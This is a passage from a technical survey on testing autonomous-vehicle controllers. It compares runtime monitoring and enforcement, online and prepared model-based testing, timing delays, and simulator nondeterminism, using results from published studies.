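The researchers designed no test for either problem, which supports their argument that recorded driving can save much of the work of designing scenarios. But almost any test in which a car slowed down would have exposed the message fault if somebody had checked the messages, so finding it depended as much on the requirement as on the recording. The data were also unusually good because a motion-capture system tracked the cars. In addition, the researchers chose several thresholds from their own experience.

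Checking after the run also works with prepared scenarios. In 2023, the Grenoble researchers who had generated relevant CARLA scenarios from a formal model used them to check a perception system that estimates the probability of a collision. They logged its estimates alongside what happened in the simulator, then analysed the recorded traces with a model checker and statistics. They needed many traces because a single run can't show whether a 30% risk was the right estimate.

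### Monitors that intervene

A monitor that detects an unsafe command can also replace it, which researchers call runtime enforcement. ModelPlex allows for this with a fallback action that engineers have proved safe. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) applies the idea to an adaptive cruise control whose main controller is assumed to be faulty.

Two groups tried using enforcement to keep AI agents from crashing on a simulated motorway with one or three lanes. Both were working on a problem posed for ABZ 2025, a conference on formal methods.

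Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking*, have the agent rank its possible actions. Before each decision, their program copies the current traffic into a formal model. It takes the agent's favourite action and searches for a way in which the time to collision could fall below two seconds before the next check. If it finds one, it tries the next action on the list, and it selects the first action for which it finds none. Looking only one cycle ahead keeps the search short. They report that the method effectively prevented collisions, with a minor loss of driving efficiency.

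*Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time* (Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, 2025) uses explicit rules instead. Asmeta is a set of tools for modelling systems as state machines and verifying them. In the basic version, the model slows the car whenever the gap is shorter than the distance given by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Other versions add rules for speeding up when the road is clear and for moving to a free lane on the right. The researchers checked the rules with a model checker, then ran the same model alongside the agent.

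The experiments tested ordinary agents and adversarial ones, which had been rewarded in training for causing collisions. Agents crashed in 210 of 400 runs without enforcement and in one of 800 runs with it. Most of this difference comes from the adversarial agents, which crashed in all 200 of their runs without enforcement. The ordinary agents crashed in ten of their 200, always on the three-lane road. The one crash under enforcement happened because the program could observe only the four nearest vehicles ahead, and the relevant car was not among them until too late. That run used one decision per second. At two per second, no enforced run ended in a crash.

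The overhead averaged at most 6.07 seconds per run of 100 simulated seconds. At two decisions per second, that is about 30 milliseconds per decision.

The most cautious rule reproduced the problem of the parked car. It slowed one ordinary agent so much that the car ahead drove out of range. The enforcement then switched off, and the agent, which drove poorly on an empty road, stopped. It covered 80 metres on average, compared with 970 without enforcement. Under the basic version, which requires a shorter gap, the same agent covered 890 metres. When the basic version was combined with the rule for speeding up, the agent covered 1,440 metres, but the program overrode 40% of its decisions.

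Correcting a controller is a different task from testing it. After the first correction, the car is in a situation the controller would not have reached alone, so the rest of the run tests the controller and the enforcement program together. An adversarial agent that almost never crashes under enforcement still drives no better on its own. The useful result for a test is the moment when the program would have intervened. Engineers can record these moments without changing the controller's commands, but they would have to separate safety interventions from those that only enforce a preference for the right-hand lane.

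### Situations that never arise

The main objection to monitoring is that it checks only the situations that happen to occur. The rule about braking within 200 ms holds on any drive without an obstacle report, even if the car has no working brakes. At a minimum, engineers need to count how often a rule's condition was met as well as how often the rule was broken.

Supporters can reply that driving data is plentiful. If a dangerous situation arises on average once in 100,000 kilometres, a fleet has to drive about 300,000 kilometres for a 95% chance of meeting it at least once. A fleet of 1,000 cars can do that in a day if each car drives 300 kilometres. Engineers can also keep the recordings and check them against rules they think of later.

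The reply is weaker for faults that appear occasionally. If the controller mishandles this situation one time in a hundred, the same fleet needs about 100 days for a 95% chance of recording a failure, while a tester who can create the situation in a simulator needs about 300 runs. A failure on a public road may also injure somebody. Much of the driving may have to be repeated for a new version of the software, because the old recordings contain only the old version's reactions.

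Schallau and colleagues propose combining the approaches. Their classifier can list the combinations of features missing from a recording, and they plan to generate simulations and choose driving routes to fill the gaps.

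## Whether online tests find faults that prepared tests miss

Supporters of online testing expect long, adaptive runs to find faults that appear only after many steps, in situations nobody planned. Supporters of prepared suites reply that a random tester may never produce the one sequence that exposes a rare fault, whereas a tool that works through the model in advance can deliberately include that sequence in the suite.

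Engineers can check both predictions by planting known faults in a program and counting how many each method catches. The most relevant experiments of this kind tested a communication protocol and a small train controller, not a car.

### A chat program with 27 faulty versions

Belinfante, Feenstra and colleagues (1999), in *Formal Test Automation*, tested a simple conference protocol, which lets users join a conference, exchange messages and leave, as in a chat room. They used one version they believed was correct and 27 versions with one deliberate fault each. Six of the faulty versions failed to send an output, four skipped a check, and 17 did not properly update the list of participants. The testers did not know which faults they were looking for.

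Two of the faulty versions accepted messages from outsiders. TorX's models did not rule this out, so those versions conformed under ioco, and TorX could catch at most 25 faulty versions. It caught all 25 by choosing steps at random, in runs of up to 500 steps with different random seeds. The number of steps it needed depended on chance. With one model, TorX took between 24 and 498 steps to expose the same fault, so one run found it only two steps before the limit.

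The researchers also prepared tests with a tool called Autolink, which needs a person to work out each scenario. They made 15 scenarios, at an average of 12 minutes each, and the tool ran out of memory on two. The other 13 produced a clear fail for only six of the 25 versions. For another 14 versions, the worst result was a time-out, which the researchers considered a serious warning, and five versions passed every test. When the prepared tests found a fault, they were often quicker than TorX. They exposed one fault in 7 steps, compared with 28 to 146 for TorX.

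The comparison was uneven because the two methods used different models and 13 tests are very few. Belinfante and colleagues warned against drawing general conclusions from it.

In a second paper, *Formal Test Automation* (2000), du Bousquet, Ramangalahy and colleagues tested the same programs with TGV. They used a slightly modified version of one of TorX's models and the same conformance relation, which makes the comparison fairer. TorX only executed tests that TGV had already computed, so the online results still come from the 1999 experiment.

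The researchers wrote 19 test purposes by hand, covering joining, leaving and sending data, and TGV turned them into 34 tests. This took four hours, and the tests caught 24 of the 25 faults. The researchers then wrote seven more purposes to catch the last fault, this time using their knowledge of the kinds of faults in the programs. These didn't catch it either, and the researchers gave up after ten hours of work.

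They then simulated the model at random, saved 200 traces of 200 steps each, and used a script to turn the traces into test purposes. The tests that TGV computed from these purposes caught all 25 faults. The researchers could not explain why their own purposes had missed one.

| Method | Tests chosen | Human work on choosing tests | Faults caught, of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TorX, random steps | during the run | none | 25 |
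| TGV, random test purposes | before the run | a conversion script | 25 |
| TGV, hand-written test purposes | before the run | ten hours | 24 |
| Autolink, hand-made scenarios | before the run | about three hours | 6, plus 14 time-outs |

Random choice caught every fault whether the choices were made before or during the run, so randomness helped here rather than adaptation. Du Bousquet and colleagues concluded that TGV and TorX were equally able to detect faults in this protocol, as they had expected because both tools use the same conformance relation. Goga (2001), in *Comparing TorX, Autolink, TGV and UIO test algorithms*, ranked four algorithms by the detection power of their conformance relations and found the protocol results consistent with the theory.

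But the faults may have been too easy to catch. If both methods catch every fault, the experiment cannot show which is better at catching harder ones.

Failures in random tests also took work to diagnose. The traces contained many events unrelated to the fault, so the researchers had to remove events and rerun the test until they had a short sequence that explained the failure. A failure during a long random drive through traffic would probably be even harder to diagnose.

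### Faults that nobody had planted

In *An Industrial Evaluation of Formal Black-Box Testing Methods*, Weiglhofer and Wotawa (2008) compared TorX and TGV on two working internet-telephony servers, which record where each user can be reached. They used TGV with five handwritten test purposes. Separately, they made faulty copies of the model and had TGV compute a test to detect each one.

| Method | Tests | Functions run in the open-source server | Faults found, open-source server | Faults found, commercial server |
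|---|---|---|---|---|
| TorX, random steps | 5,000 | 73% | 4 | 5 |
| TGV, hand-written test purposes | 5,408 | 78% | 4 | 9 |
| TGV, faulty models | 72 | 70% | 4 | 6 |

Both predictions were partly correct. In each server, TorX found a fault that the prepared tests had missed, using a message sequence that none of them contained. But the hand-written test purposes covered a complex sequence that makes the server use additional functions, and TorX never produced it. Adding more random runs did not increase the share of functions TorX reached.

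Each TorX run stopped after at most 25 steps, so the study is not a good test of how well long runs find faults. The number of failing tests is also a poor measure of success, since nine faults caused 4,028 tests from the hand-written test purposes to fail on the commercial server.

### A train controller with deadlines

The best evidence on timing faults comes from T-UPPAAL, the forerunner of UPPAAL-TRON. Larsen and colleagues tested a controller for four railway tracks that share a station. If a train approaches while the station is occupied, the controller must signal it to stop within 5 time units. Once the station is free, the controller has 5 units to release the waiting train that arrived first. The controller was a C++ program of about 100 lines, and the model of the controller and trains consisted of nine timed automata.

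The researchers made six faulty versions and tested each 1,100 times.

| Fault | Average inputs to expose it | Most inputs needed | Average duration, in time units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops train 3 one unit too late | 4.8 | 16 | 69 |
| Stops train 1 instead of train 3 | 4.6 | 13 | 66 |
| Never stops train 3 | 4.7 | 14 | 66 |
| Overwrites the third train in the queue with the fourth | 8.5 | 18 | 165 |
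| Lets the last train to arrive go first | 5.6 | 12 | 90 |
| Ignores train 3 if it arrives too soon | 14.1 | 92 | 300 |

Every faulty version failed every run. The correct version passed every run, although each lasted 100,000 time units and included at least 3,565 inputs. The hardest fault to expose depended on the exact moment a train arrived.

These results show that an online tester can reliably catch timing faults in a small program, but Larsen and colleagues did not run any prepared tests, so we can't tell whether those would have missed the faults. A test in which all four trains arrive before any of them leaves might well expose the queue fault, and an engineer could easily write it in advance.

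### What one night of random testing can establish

By the completeness theorem of Larsen and colleagues, a random tester eventually exposes every non-conforming system that meets their assumptions. Their proof includes a lower bound on how likely this is after a given number of attempts. Suppose a particular sequence of *K* inputs and *D* time units exposes the fault, and each of the tester's random choices has a probability of at least *p*. Then

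ε = *p*^(*K* + *D*),  P(fault exposed before restart *k*) ≥ 1 − (1 − ε)^(*k* − 1).

The queue fault in the train controller took at least 6 inputs and 28 time units to expose. If *p* were ¼, ε for a sequence of that length would be 4⁻³⁴, or about 1 in 3 × 10²⁰. At one attempt per second, the formula would guarantee a 95% chance of exposing the fault only after about 28 trillion years. But T-UPPAAL found the fault in every run, after 8.5 inputs on average. The bound is so pessimistic because it counts only one of the many sequences that expose the fault.

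Simple statistics are therefore more useful than the theorem for planning a night of testing. Suppose a tester completes 960 independent 30-second drives in eight hours and none fails. With 95% confidence, fewer than about 1 in 320 drives generated in the same way would fail. But a fault that appears in one drive in 10,000 would have a 91% chance of going unnoticed that night. The figures also depend on the tester's random choices, which may not resemble real traffic.

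Changing the probabilities of random choices can help a lot. UPPAAL-TRON gives every option equal probability at each random choice, according to *Final Algorithms and Evaluation* (Nielsen, Stoelinga and Timmer, 2011), but Tretmans and Brinksma describe how TorX lets the user give some groups of inputs more weight.

When "clear" and "obstacle" signals are equally likely, a tester needs about 3,070 attempts for a 95% chance of exposing the toy controller's fault, which appears after ten "clear" signals in a row. If the probability of "clear" is raised to 90%, seven attempts are enough, but a fault that needs ten "obstacle" signals in a row then has only a one in ten billion chance of being exposed per attempt. Weighting the signals therefore works only if the tester has some idea of where the faults might be, and a person writing test purposes needs the same knowledge.

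### Measuring the coverage of an online run

An online tester can log each run and count afterwards which of the model's states and transitions the run visited. This is harder when the model is nondeterministic. After "clear", the toy model may be in either of two states, and the tester can't count either transition as covered until the controller drives off or stays silent. Larsen and colleagues planned to estimate coverage during the run and use the estimate to guide the random choices, which would give an online tester some of the advantages of a planned suite.

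If the source code is available, engineers can also measure how much of it the tests execute. Nielsen and colleagues report a comparison of tools by this measure, using a small program for the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. JTorX, a successor to TorX, executed 96% of the lines, and UPPAAL-TRON executed 92%. GraphWalker also reached 96%, but they found no way for it to check whether the outputs were correct. They did not consider the differences in coverage significant, and noted that a real comparison would also need the length and duration of the tests.

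Another approach is to measure how different the untested behaviours are from the tested ones. Tretmans and Brinksma describe a distance between traces that depends on assumptions, for example that a few repetitions of a loop can represent many. The farther the untested traces are from the tested ones, the worse the coverage. This may work for a protocol, but the autopilots that passed a hard test and then failed an easier one are a reason not to rely on such assumptions for cars.

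Counting states and transitions also gives a result that depends on how somebody wrote the model. *A Semantic Framework for Test Coverage*, by Brinksma, Stoelinga and Brandán Briones, proposes basing coverage on the system's behaviour instead. *Evaluating and Predicting Actual Test Coverage* (Timmer, 2008) develops a measure for tests that have already run. A fault counts as completely covered if a run has shown that it is present, and as partly covered if a run has increased confidence that it is absent. For instance, a controller with a fault that makes it ignore an obstacle half the time has a 1 in 8 chance of responding correctly three times in a row, so three correct responses only partly cover that fault.

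In *Interpreting a Successful Testing Process*, Stoelinga and Timmer estimate the faults still expected after a system has passed its tests, weighted by severity. This approach suits online testing well because the tests don't exist until they run, and a nondeterministic controller may need several attempts to reveal a fault. It is difficult to apply to a car because an engineer would need credible estimates of how likely each fault is and how often it would show itself, which are especially hard to get for an end-to-end neural network.

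### Steering errors that add up

*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) uses "offline" and "online" in the neural-network sense, where offline tests use recorded data and online tests use closed-loop driving. It compares them on two publicly available networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, which steer a car from camera images.

For each of 50 random scenarios, the researchers first gave the networks a fixed sequence of simulated images. A network passed if its steering angle was wrong by less than 2.5 degrees on average. The researchers then let the network steer in the simulator, and it passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the centre of its lane.

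| Result | Autumn | Chauffeur |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable in both tests | 4 | 9 |
| Acceptable on recorded data only | 22 | 17 |
| Acceptable in closed-loop driving only | 0 | 0 |
| Unacceptable in both tests | 24 | 24 |

Online tests and tests on recorded data disagreed in 44% of the scenarios for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur, and each time the recorded data gave the more favourable result. In one scenario, the network was never wrong by more than a degree on any image, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. Small errors had accumulated, which can happen only in a closed loop. A car travelling at 15 metres per second drifts 26 centimetres sideways every second if its heading is off by one degree.

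The one-sided result is partly due to how badly the networks drove. Autumn failed 46 of the 50 closed-loop tests, which left only four scenarios in which the recorded data could have been stricter. Still, errors do build up in closed-loop driving, which is a strong reason to run closed-loop tests, whether prepared or online, long enough for this to happen. An online tester might find more faults by waiting until the car has drifted and then sending another vehicle towards it, but Ul Haq and colleagues did not test this.

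### What one car company uses

Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 practitioners at a long-established car company for *From Research to Practice*. Many of the company's scenarios still come from logged drives, and its engineers cannot freely search or modify them. The company also uses real-world data for coverage-driven testing and uses statistical methods to concentrate simulations on rare failures. It is now moving from static tests towards closed-loop tests, in which the traffic reacts to the car.

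The practitioners discussed 17 research papers, most of them on generating critical scenarios for end-to-end systems. They found one method, in which the surrounding vehicles learn to create dangerous situations during the run, highly relevant. They were less convinced by another that changes the surroundings during the run to make the car violate specific requirements, because its scenarios were hard to interpret and might be unrealistic. They also valued a method for calculating the hardest situation a car can still handle. Li and colleagues' prepared tests at junctions use a similar idea.

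So these practitioners cared more about whether a scenario was realistic and whether a method would fit their existing tools than about when the inputs were chosen. The evidence comes from only one company, and the papers covered only end-to-end systems. The practitioners also could not tell which methods worked best, and they asked for a common framework to compare them. They had no settled answer on how much coverage to aim for or how much was achievable.

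### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared the methods fairly, with the same car controller, model, seeded faults and computing time for each. A fair comparison would need at least four groups: random tests prepared in advance, random tests chosen online, tests aimed at a purpose and prepared in advance, and tests aimed at a purpose and chosen online. Otherwise, as with the chat program, one could easily mistake a benefit of random choice for a benefit of online testing.

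A comparison would need faults hard enough that no method catches them all. Some should require long sequences of inputs, and some should depend on exact timing. Others should appear only after several points where the controller has more than one correct response. Online testing ought to have its greatest advantage on this last group, because it doesn't need a branch prepared for each response.

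Equal computing time also needs a careful definition. Preparing a suite takes a lot of computing time at first, but engineers can reuse it for the next version of the software, whereas an online tester has to compute its steps again in every run. The researchers should therefore repeat the comparison on several versions, and separately report the hours people spend writing test purposes and diagnosing failures. They should also run it with and without a simulator that pauses while the tester computes. The runs with pauses would show how well each method chooses its tests, but in the other runs an online tester might miss a fault only because it was too slow.

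## Whether the tester can keep pace with the controller

An online tester has to choose its next input while the car is moving. At 15 metres per second, a car covers 4.5 metres in 300 milliseconds. If the tester takes that long to decide where a pedestrian should step out, the pedestrian appears 4.5 metres closer to the car than intended, unless the tester predicted where the car would be by then.

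The controller can also act while the tester is still choosing an input. Nielsen and colleagues point out that time is neither an input nor an output, because the tester and the system can each let it pass or act first. If the controller produces an output before the tester's input arrives, the tester has chosen that input based on an outdated set of possible states.

### Delays on the link

Suppose a controller must brake within 200 ms of receiving an obstacle report, and it brakes after 180 ms. The report takes 30 ms to reach the controller, and the brake command takes another 30 ms to reach the tester. The tester measures 240 ms and fails the controller, even though it braked in time.

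If the two delays always add up to exactly 60 ms, the tester can subtract that from its measurement. But if their sum varies between 0 and 60 ms, a measurement of 240 ms could come from a correct controller that took 180 ms or from a slow one that took 230 ms. Only a measurement of 200 ms or less shows that the controller was on time, and only one above 260 ms shows that it was late.

| Controller's true response time | What the tester measures | Result |
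|---|---|---|
| up to 140 ms | at most 200 ms | always a pass |
| 140 to 200 ms | up to 260 ms | a pass or undecided |
| 200 to 260 ms | 200 to 320 ms | a fail or undecided |
| over 260 ms | over 260 ms | always a fail |

The tester has to raise its limit to 260 ms to avoid ever failing a correct controller, but it then passes some controllers that are too slow. If all delays between 0 and 60 ms are equally likely, a controller that always takes 210 ms fails only one run in six. Repeating the test helps if the response time is constant, because the shortest measurement then comes from the run with the least delay. It helps much less if the response time varies.

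### Messages that cross

Delays can also change the order of events. Here is a run of the amended brake/go model with a constant delay of 30 ms each way.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | the tester sends "clear" |
| 30 ms | "clear" reaches the controller |
| 50 ms | the controller outputs "go" |
| 60 ms | the tester sends "obstacle" |
| 80 ms | "go" reaches the tester |
| 90 ms | "obstacle" reaches the controller |

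The controller drove off before the obstacle report arrived, which the model allows. But the tester recorded the events in the order "clear", "obstacle", "go". After "clear" and "obstacle", the model is in *Blocked* and allows only "brake", so a correct controller fails the test again.

The simplest way to keep messages from crossing is for the tester to wait for an output or a confirmed silence before sending each input. But the tester then can't present an obstacle just as the car starts to move, which is a situation worth testing.

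Another remedy is to include the link in the model. Larsen, Mikucionis and colleagues (2005), in *Testing Real-Time Embedded Software using UPPAAL-TRON*, note that a modeller may have to treat the adapter as part of the system under test. The modeller could add a queue in each direction, so that the model accepts every order of events the delays could produce. This makes the model larger and more lenient. It accepts the sequence "clear", "obstacle", "go" from the correct controller and from a faulty one that received the obstacle report and drove off anyway.

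Exact times can separate these two cases. If the delay is always 30 ms each way and the tester receives "go" less than 60 ms after sending "obstacle", the controller must have sent "go" before the obstacle report arrived. In the example, the gap is 20 ms. If the delay varies, an adapter right beside the controller can record when each message arrives and leaves. All these times must refer to the same clock. UPPAAL-TRON uses the test computer's clock, but Nielsen and colleagues wanted users to be able to choose the system's own clock or an independent one.

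Even a perfect record of arrival times doesn't show which messages the controller had read when it made a decision. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in Apollo and Autoware. Both systems' planning modules always give the same output for the same input. But each system's modules run at their own frequencies, so the planner may read slightly older or newer messages each time a scenario runs.

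DeFT records the messages that the modules exchange. For each planned trajectory, it searches the messages published beforehand for a combination that makes the planner reproduce that trajectory. The researchers used it to reliably reproduce the planning decisions behind 658 collisions in Apollo. A tester could use DeFT to correct a verdict after a run, provided that the planner can run on its own, but not to choose the next input while the car is moving.

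### Lessons from a refrigeration controller

Larsen and colleagues ran into several of these problems in UPPAAL-TRON's first industrial case study, which tested a Danfoss controller for industrial refrigerators. The device switches a compressor on and off to keep the temperature within a range, controls defrosting, and sounds an alarm if the room stays too warm for too long. Their model had 18 timed automata and 14 clocks.

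Messages from UPPAAL-TRON passed through a second computer and a gateway before reaching the controller. These three network hops added delay and made the timing of events uncertain. Danfoss had designed the interface for operators supervising the equipment. It did not let the researchers set sensor readings, so they had to alter a calibration setting to simulate a change in room temperature. They concluded that a product needs an interface suitable for testing.

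To allow for the delays, the model accepted each output within a window of time, which was 2 seconds for the compressor. That tolerance is reasonable for a refrigerator, whose time limits range from seconds to hours, but useless for a car that has to brake within 200 ms.

The written requirements gave no timing tolerances, so the researchers found them by experiment. When the controller failed a test, they revised the model or loosened the tolerance. When it passed, they tightened the tolerance until it failed. They then asked Danfoss engineers whether the resulting behaviour was acceptable. A model made this way describes the device's behaviour as observed through that particular link, so testers can use it to detect whether a later version is slower. The engineers had to judge whether the original version was already too slow.

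Wide tolerances also slowed the tester down. When the temperature crossed the limit for switching on the compressor, the compressor might or might not already have been running, so the tester had to track both possibilities. Further uncertain events multiplied the combinations. Most of the time the tester had fewer than a few hundred states to track, and updating about 100 took a few milliseconds. The largest sets, with around 3,000 states, were rare but took about 300 ms. A slow link therefore delays messages and also requires wider tolerances, which increase the tester's computing time.

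For faster systems, Larsen and colleagues planned to split the tool into two programs. One would simulate the surroundings in real time, and the other would check the outputs, after the run if necessary. The real-time program would then have a much smaller model to process. This suits random testing, where a late verdict does little harm. It is less suitable for a tester steering towards a test purpose, because such a tester must track during the run which states the controller may be in.

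### Recognising silence

A tester must also allow for delay on the link before it concludes that a controller is silent. If the controller may take 200 ms to respond and the link may add up to 60 ms, the tester must wait 260 ms. If it waits less, it could record silence while a correct "brake" is still on its way. A longer wait also avoids this error, but the car keeps moving, and the tester may miss the moment for the next input.

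According to Nielsen and colleagues, researchers have often debated whether timed testing needs the concept of silence, since a test can observe silence only for a limited time. They describe a conformance relation that omits the concept and instead treats a fixed delay as an observable event that can occur repeatedly. In an unrestricted environment, this relation is equivalent to the one UPPAAL-TRON uses. If the fixed delay were 50 ms, the model of a controller with a 200 ms limit would allow at most four such delays between "obstacle" and "brake".

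A car's controller publishes steering and braking commands in every cycle, even when their values stay the same, so it is never literally silent. The adapter therefore has to detect changes in these commands. It can report "brake" when the braking command first rises above a threshold, and the tester can record silence when no such change occurs before the time-out.

If the repeated messages stop, the software has probably crashed or the link has failed, so the tester can often distinguish a crashed controller from one waiting at a red light. But a planner can hang while the next module keeps repeating its last command, so the adapter should check that each module is still publishing.

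Another solution is to have the software send an explicit message when it has no output. Nielsen and colleagues added such a message to the program they tested with GAST, a tool that had to alternate between writing an input and reading an output. In a simulator that advances in steps, an adapter can generate this message at the end of every step in which nothing changed.

### Pausing the simulator

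CARLA has a synchronous mode that advances the simulated world by a fixed amount of time, such as 50 ms, and then waits for the next commands. The TICK actions in Horel and colleagues' scenarios mark similar steps. The simulated car doesn't move during the pause, so the tester can take 300 ms or an hour to choose its next input. Messages also can't cross if every program finishes its work before the next step.

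But pausing the simulator also gives the controller unlimited time. Suppose the controller needs 400 ms to compute a braking command. The simulator applies the command at the next step, as if the computation had taken at most 50 ms. On the road, a car travelling at 15 metres per second would cover 6 metres in those 400 ms, so a dangerously slow controller can pass the test. Engineers can partly correct for this by measuring the computing time and delaying the command by the same amount of simulated time, in this case eight 50 ms steps. The measurement is reliable only if the controller runs on the same hardware as in the car, under a similar load.

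Steps also limit the precision of measurements. With 50 ms steps, responses after 160 ms and 190 ms both take effect at 200 ms.

Simulated time can also run more slowly than real time. In one of the case studies that Nielsen and colleagues review, testers ran the code of a wireless sensor network on an ordinary computer and passed inputs, outputs and clock ticks through a network connection. Simulated time advanced so slowly that long tests took a great deal of time. Synchronisation was easy for the testing tool TorXakis because its model listed every clock tick as an action. Another tool, UPPAAL-TRON, has its own clocks and needed a special adapter to match its delays to the system's ticks.

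SCSL, the scenario language for testing groups of robots, has a more general design based on a shared time tick. At each tick, every program in the test computes its next state and outputs from a snapshot of the latest inputs it has received, then sends the outputs to the others. Messages that arrive during the computation take effect at the next tick.

Controllers often run more slowly than the test equipment, so SCSL gives each type of component a cycle time. In the example by Peleska and colleagues, a rover completes one cycle every 20 ticks. It reads its inputs at the start of the cycle and keeps its outputs unchanged until the end. If an input changes several times during a cycle, the rover reads only the last value. An obstacle that appears and disappears between two readings has no effect, so a tester has to keep it in place for at least a full cycle.

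The cycle time also determines how soon the tester can expect a reaction. If an input is ready when a cycle starts, the rover's output appears 20 ticks later. If the input arrives one tick after the start, the rover reads it in the next cycle, and the output appears after 39 ticks. If the model required a reaction within 30 ticks, a correct rover would fail the test about half the time. For a communication link that takes longer than one cycle, Peleska and colleagues add a separate component with its own, slower cycle time, which makes the delay an explicit part of the test, much like a queue in the model.

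Messages in their set-up took less than 2 ms, but computation may be a bigger problem. The observers' compiled conditions take a predictable amount of time to check, but the stimulating scenarios call a constraint solver during the run, and a solver's computing time can vary considerably between problems. The published log shows a rover's position about every half second, which leaves a solver far more time than it would have with a car controller that runs ten or twenty times a second.

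### Different results from identical runs

In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) found that CARLA does not always give the same result, even when it pauses between fixed time steps. They used its synchronous mode with 50 ms steps and ran six scenarios at a T-junction 1,000 times each. The cars and pedestrians followed fixed waypoints, so no driving software was making decisions. They calculated how far the positions at each moment deviated from their average and considered a deviation of up to 1 cm acceptable.

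| Scenario | Largest deviation in all conditions | Largest deviation before any collision, with the computer at most 75% busy |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars that collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, one car hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | almost zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | almost zero | almost zero |

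Collisions and a heavily loaded computer caused most of the variation. Chance and colleagues therefore suggest ending a test at the first collision. Load matters especially for online testing, because the tester can slow down the simulator if both run on the same machine. Running the tester on a separate computer avoids this but adds a network link.

Rounding errors alone don't explain the differences, since a computer that performs the same calculations in the same order makes the same errors. But game engines divide their work among parallel threads, whose order of execution can change from run to run. Chance and colleagues also tried several settings in the underlying game engine, including one called "enhanced determinism", without significant improvement.

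*Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) shows that the problem remains. Five CARLA runs with the same scenario and random seed produced two outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until a collision.

Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin repeated 220 short CARLA scenarios with an end-to-end driving agent (*Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*). In 43.6% of them, the results differed between runs. Software testers call such tests "flaky". The rule against hitting other vehicles was among those most affected. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. But the MetaDrive scenarios were simpler too and used a different driving agent, so the simulators may not account for the whole difference.

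The driving software can also add variation. *DeFT* reports a scenario in which Apollo cut in front of a waiting car and hit it in some runs, but stopped safely behind it in 16 of 20. Among 6,158 generated scenarios, Huai and colleagues found 187 in which a collision occurred in some runs but not in others. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that a motion controller's results varied across 30 runs with the same setup, even without simulated sensor noise. The study attributes this to variations in computing time between modules that run asynchronously, and to a solver inside the controller that does not always give the same answer.

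Even Apollo, whose planning module is deterministic, therefore falls outside the completeness theorem behind UPPAAL-TRON.

### Verdicts from repeated runs

If a test fails and then passes on later runs, the failure still counts. But a late message or a flaw in the simulator may have caused it, so the tester should save the complete log of a failing run.

If a controller fails a scenario one time in five, it has a 33% chance of passing five runs in a row, and the tester needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Rarer variations take many more runs to detect. In an early trial by Chance and colleagues, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three deviated by more than about 10 cm. At that rate, a tester who stopped after 100 runs would have a 74% chance of seeing no deviation.

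Testers should report how many runs they carried out and how many failed, because under a majority vote a controller that crashes in one run out of five would pass. The failure rate also depends on the load on the test computer, which can change the order in which messages arrive.

Some researchers discard flaky tests. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discarded the 1% to 5% of its tests that gave inconsistent results. This makes a data set cleaner, but it can remove the scenarios in which a car narrowly avoids an accident, where a small difference in timing is most likely to change the outcome.

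Other researchers try to identify unreliable results with fewer repeated runs. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) used machine learning to predict from a few runs whether a test is flaky. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each test in two simulators and trusting the results more when they agree. Agreement can help engineers decide which failures to investigate first, but a failure in only one simulator may still be real.

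Online tests are harder to repeat because their inputs depend on the controller's outputs, so recorded inputs may not fit a run in which the car behaves differently. Replaying the inputs shows how often that sequence causes a failure, while rerunning the online tester shows how often its strategy finds one.

Varying results also complicate delta debugging, which shortens a failing run by removing inputs and running it again. If the shorter run passes by chance, engineers may wrongly conclude that the removed inputs were needed to cause the failure. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) examines this problem in three systems, including a mobile robot. When a random online test fails after several hours, each attempt to shorten the run might need several repetitions.

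### An experiment to settle the question

Whether online testing is practical for a car depends mainly on the tester's slowest responses. Suppose the tester has to react to the car within 100 ms, and the link takes up to 60 ms of that. It then has 40 ms to update its set of possible states and choose an input. In the refrigeration study, the largest sets took roughly a tenth of a millisecond per state, and at that speed the tester could handle about 400 states. Computers have become much faster since 2005, but a model of a car in traffic may produce many more possible states.

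Engineers could first check the tester with two dummy controllers, one that brakes exactly 180 ms after each obstacle report and one that brakes after 220 ms. A tester that can't reliably pass the first and fail the second is not accurate enough to check a real controller against a 200 ms limit.

They could then use a model that includes time limits and connect the tester to a controller such as Autoware's, running on the computer it would use in a car. In runs of several hours, they would record the longest computing times, the variation in link delay, and every input the tester sent too late. They should plant some faults that make the controller slow and others that make it choose the wrong action, and repeat the tests in a simulator that pauses.

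The real-time tester is worth the extra engineering if it meets its deadlines and catches slow responses that don't show up in the paused simulator. If it often misses its deadlines, engineers would do better to choose inputs in a paused simulator and measure the controller's response times separately on the car's hardware.

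## When a mismatch between controller and model counts as a fault

A tester that meets every deadline must still decide which differences between the controller and the model count as faults. Models contain actions such as "turn" and "brake", but cars produce continuous motion, and no two runs match exactly. *Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process* (Rausch and Oehlerking, 2018) describes a test car that repeated each of several planned manoeuvres five times under computer control. Its sideways position at a given moment differed by up to 12 centimetres between runs of the same manoeuvre. A tester that required identical positions would have failed a car that was driving normally.

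### What the adapter decides

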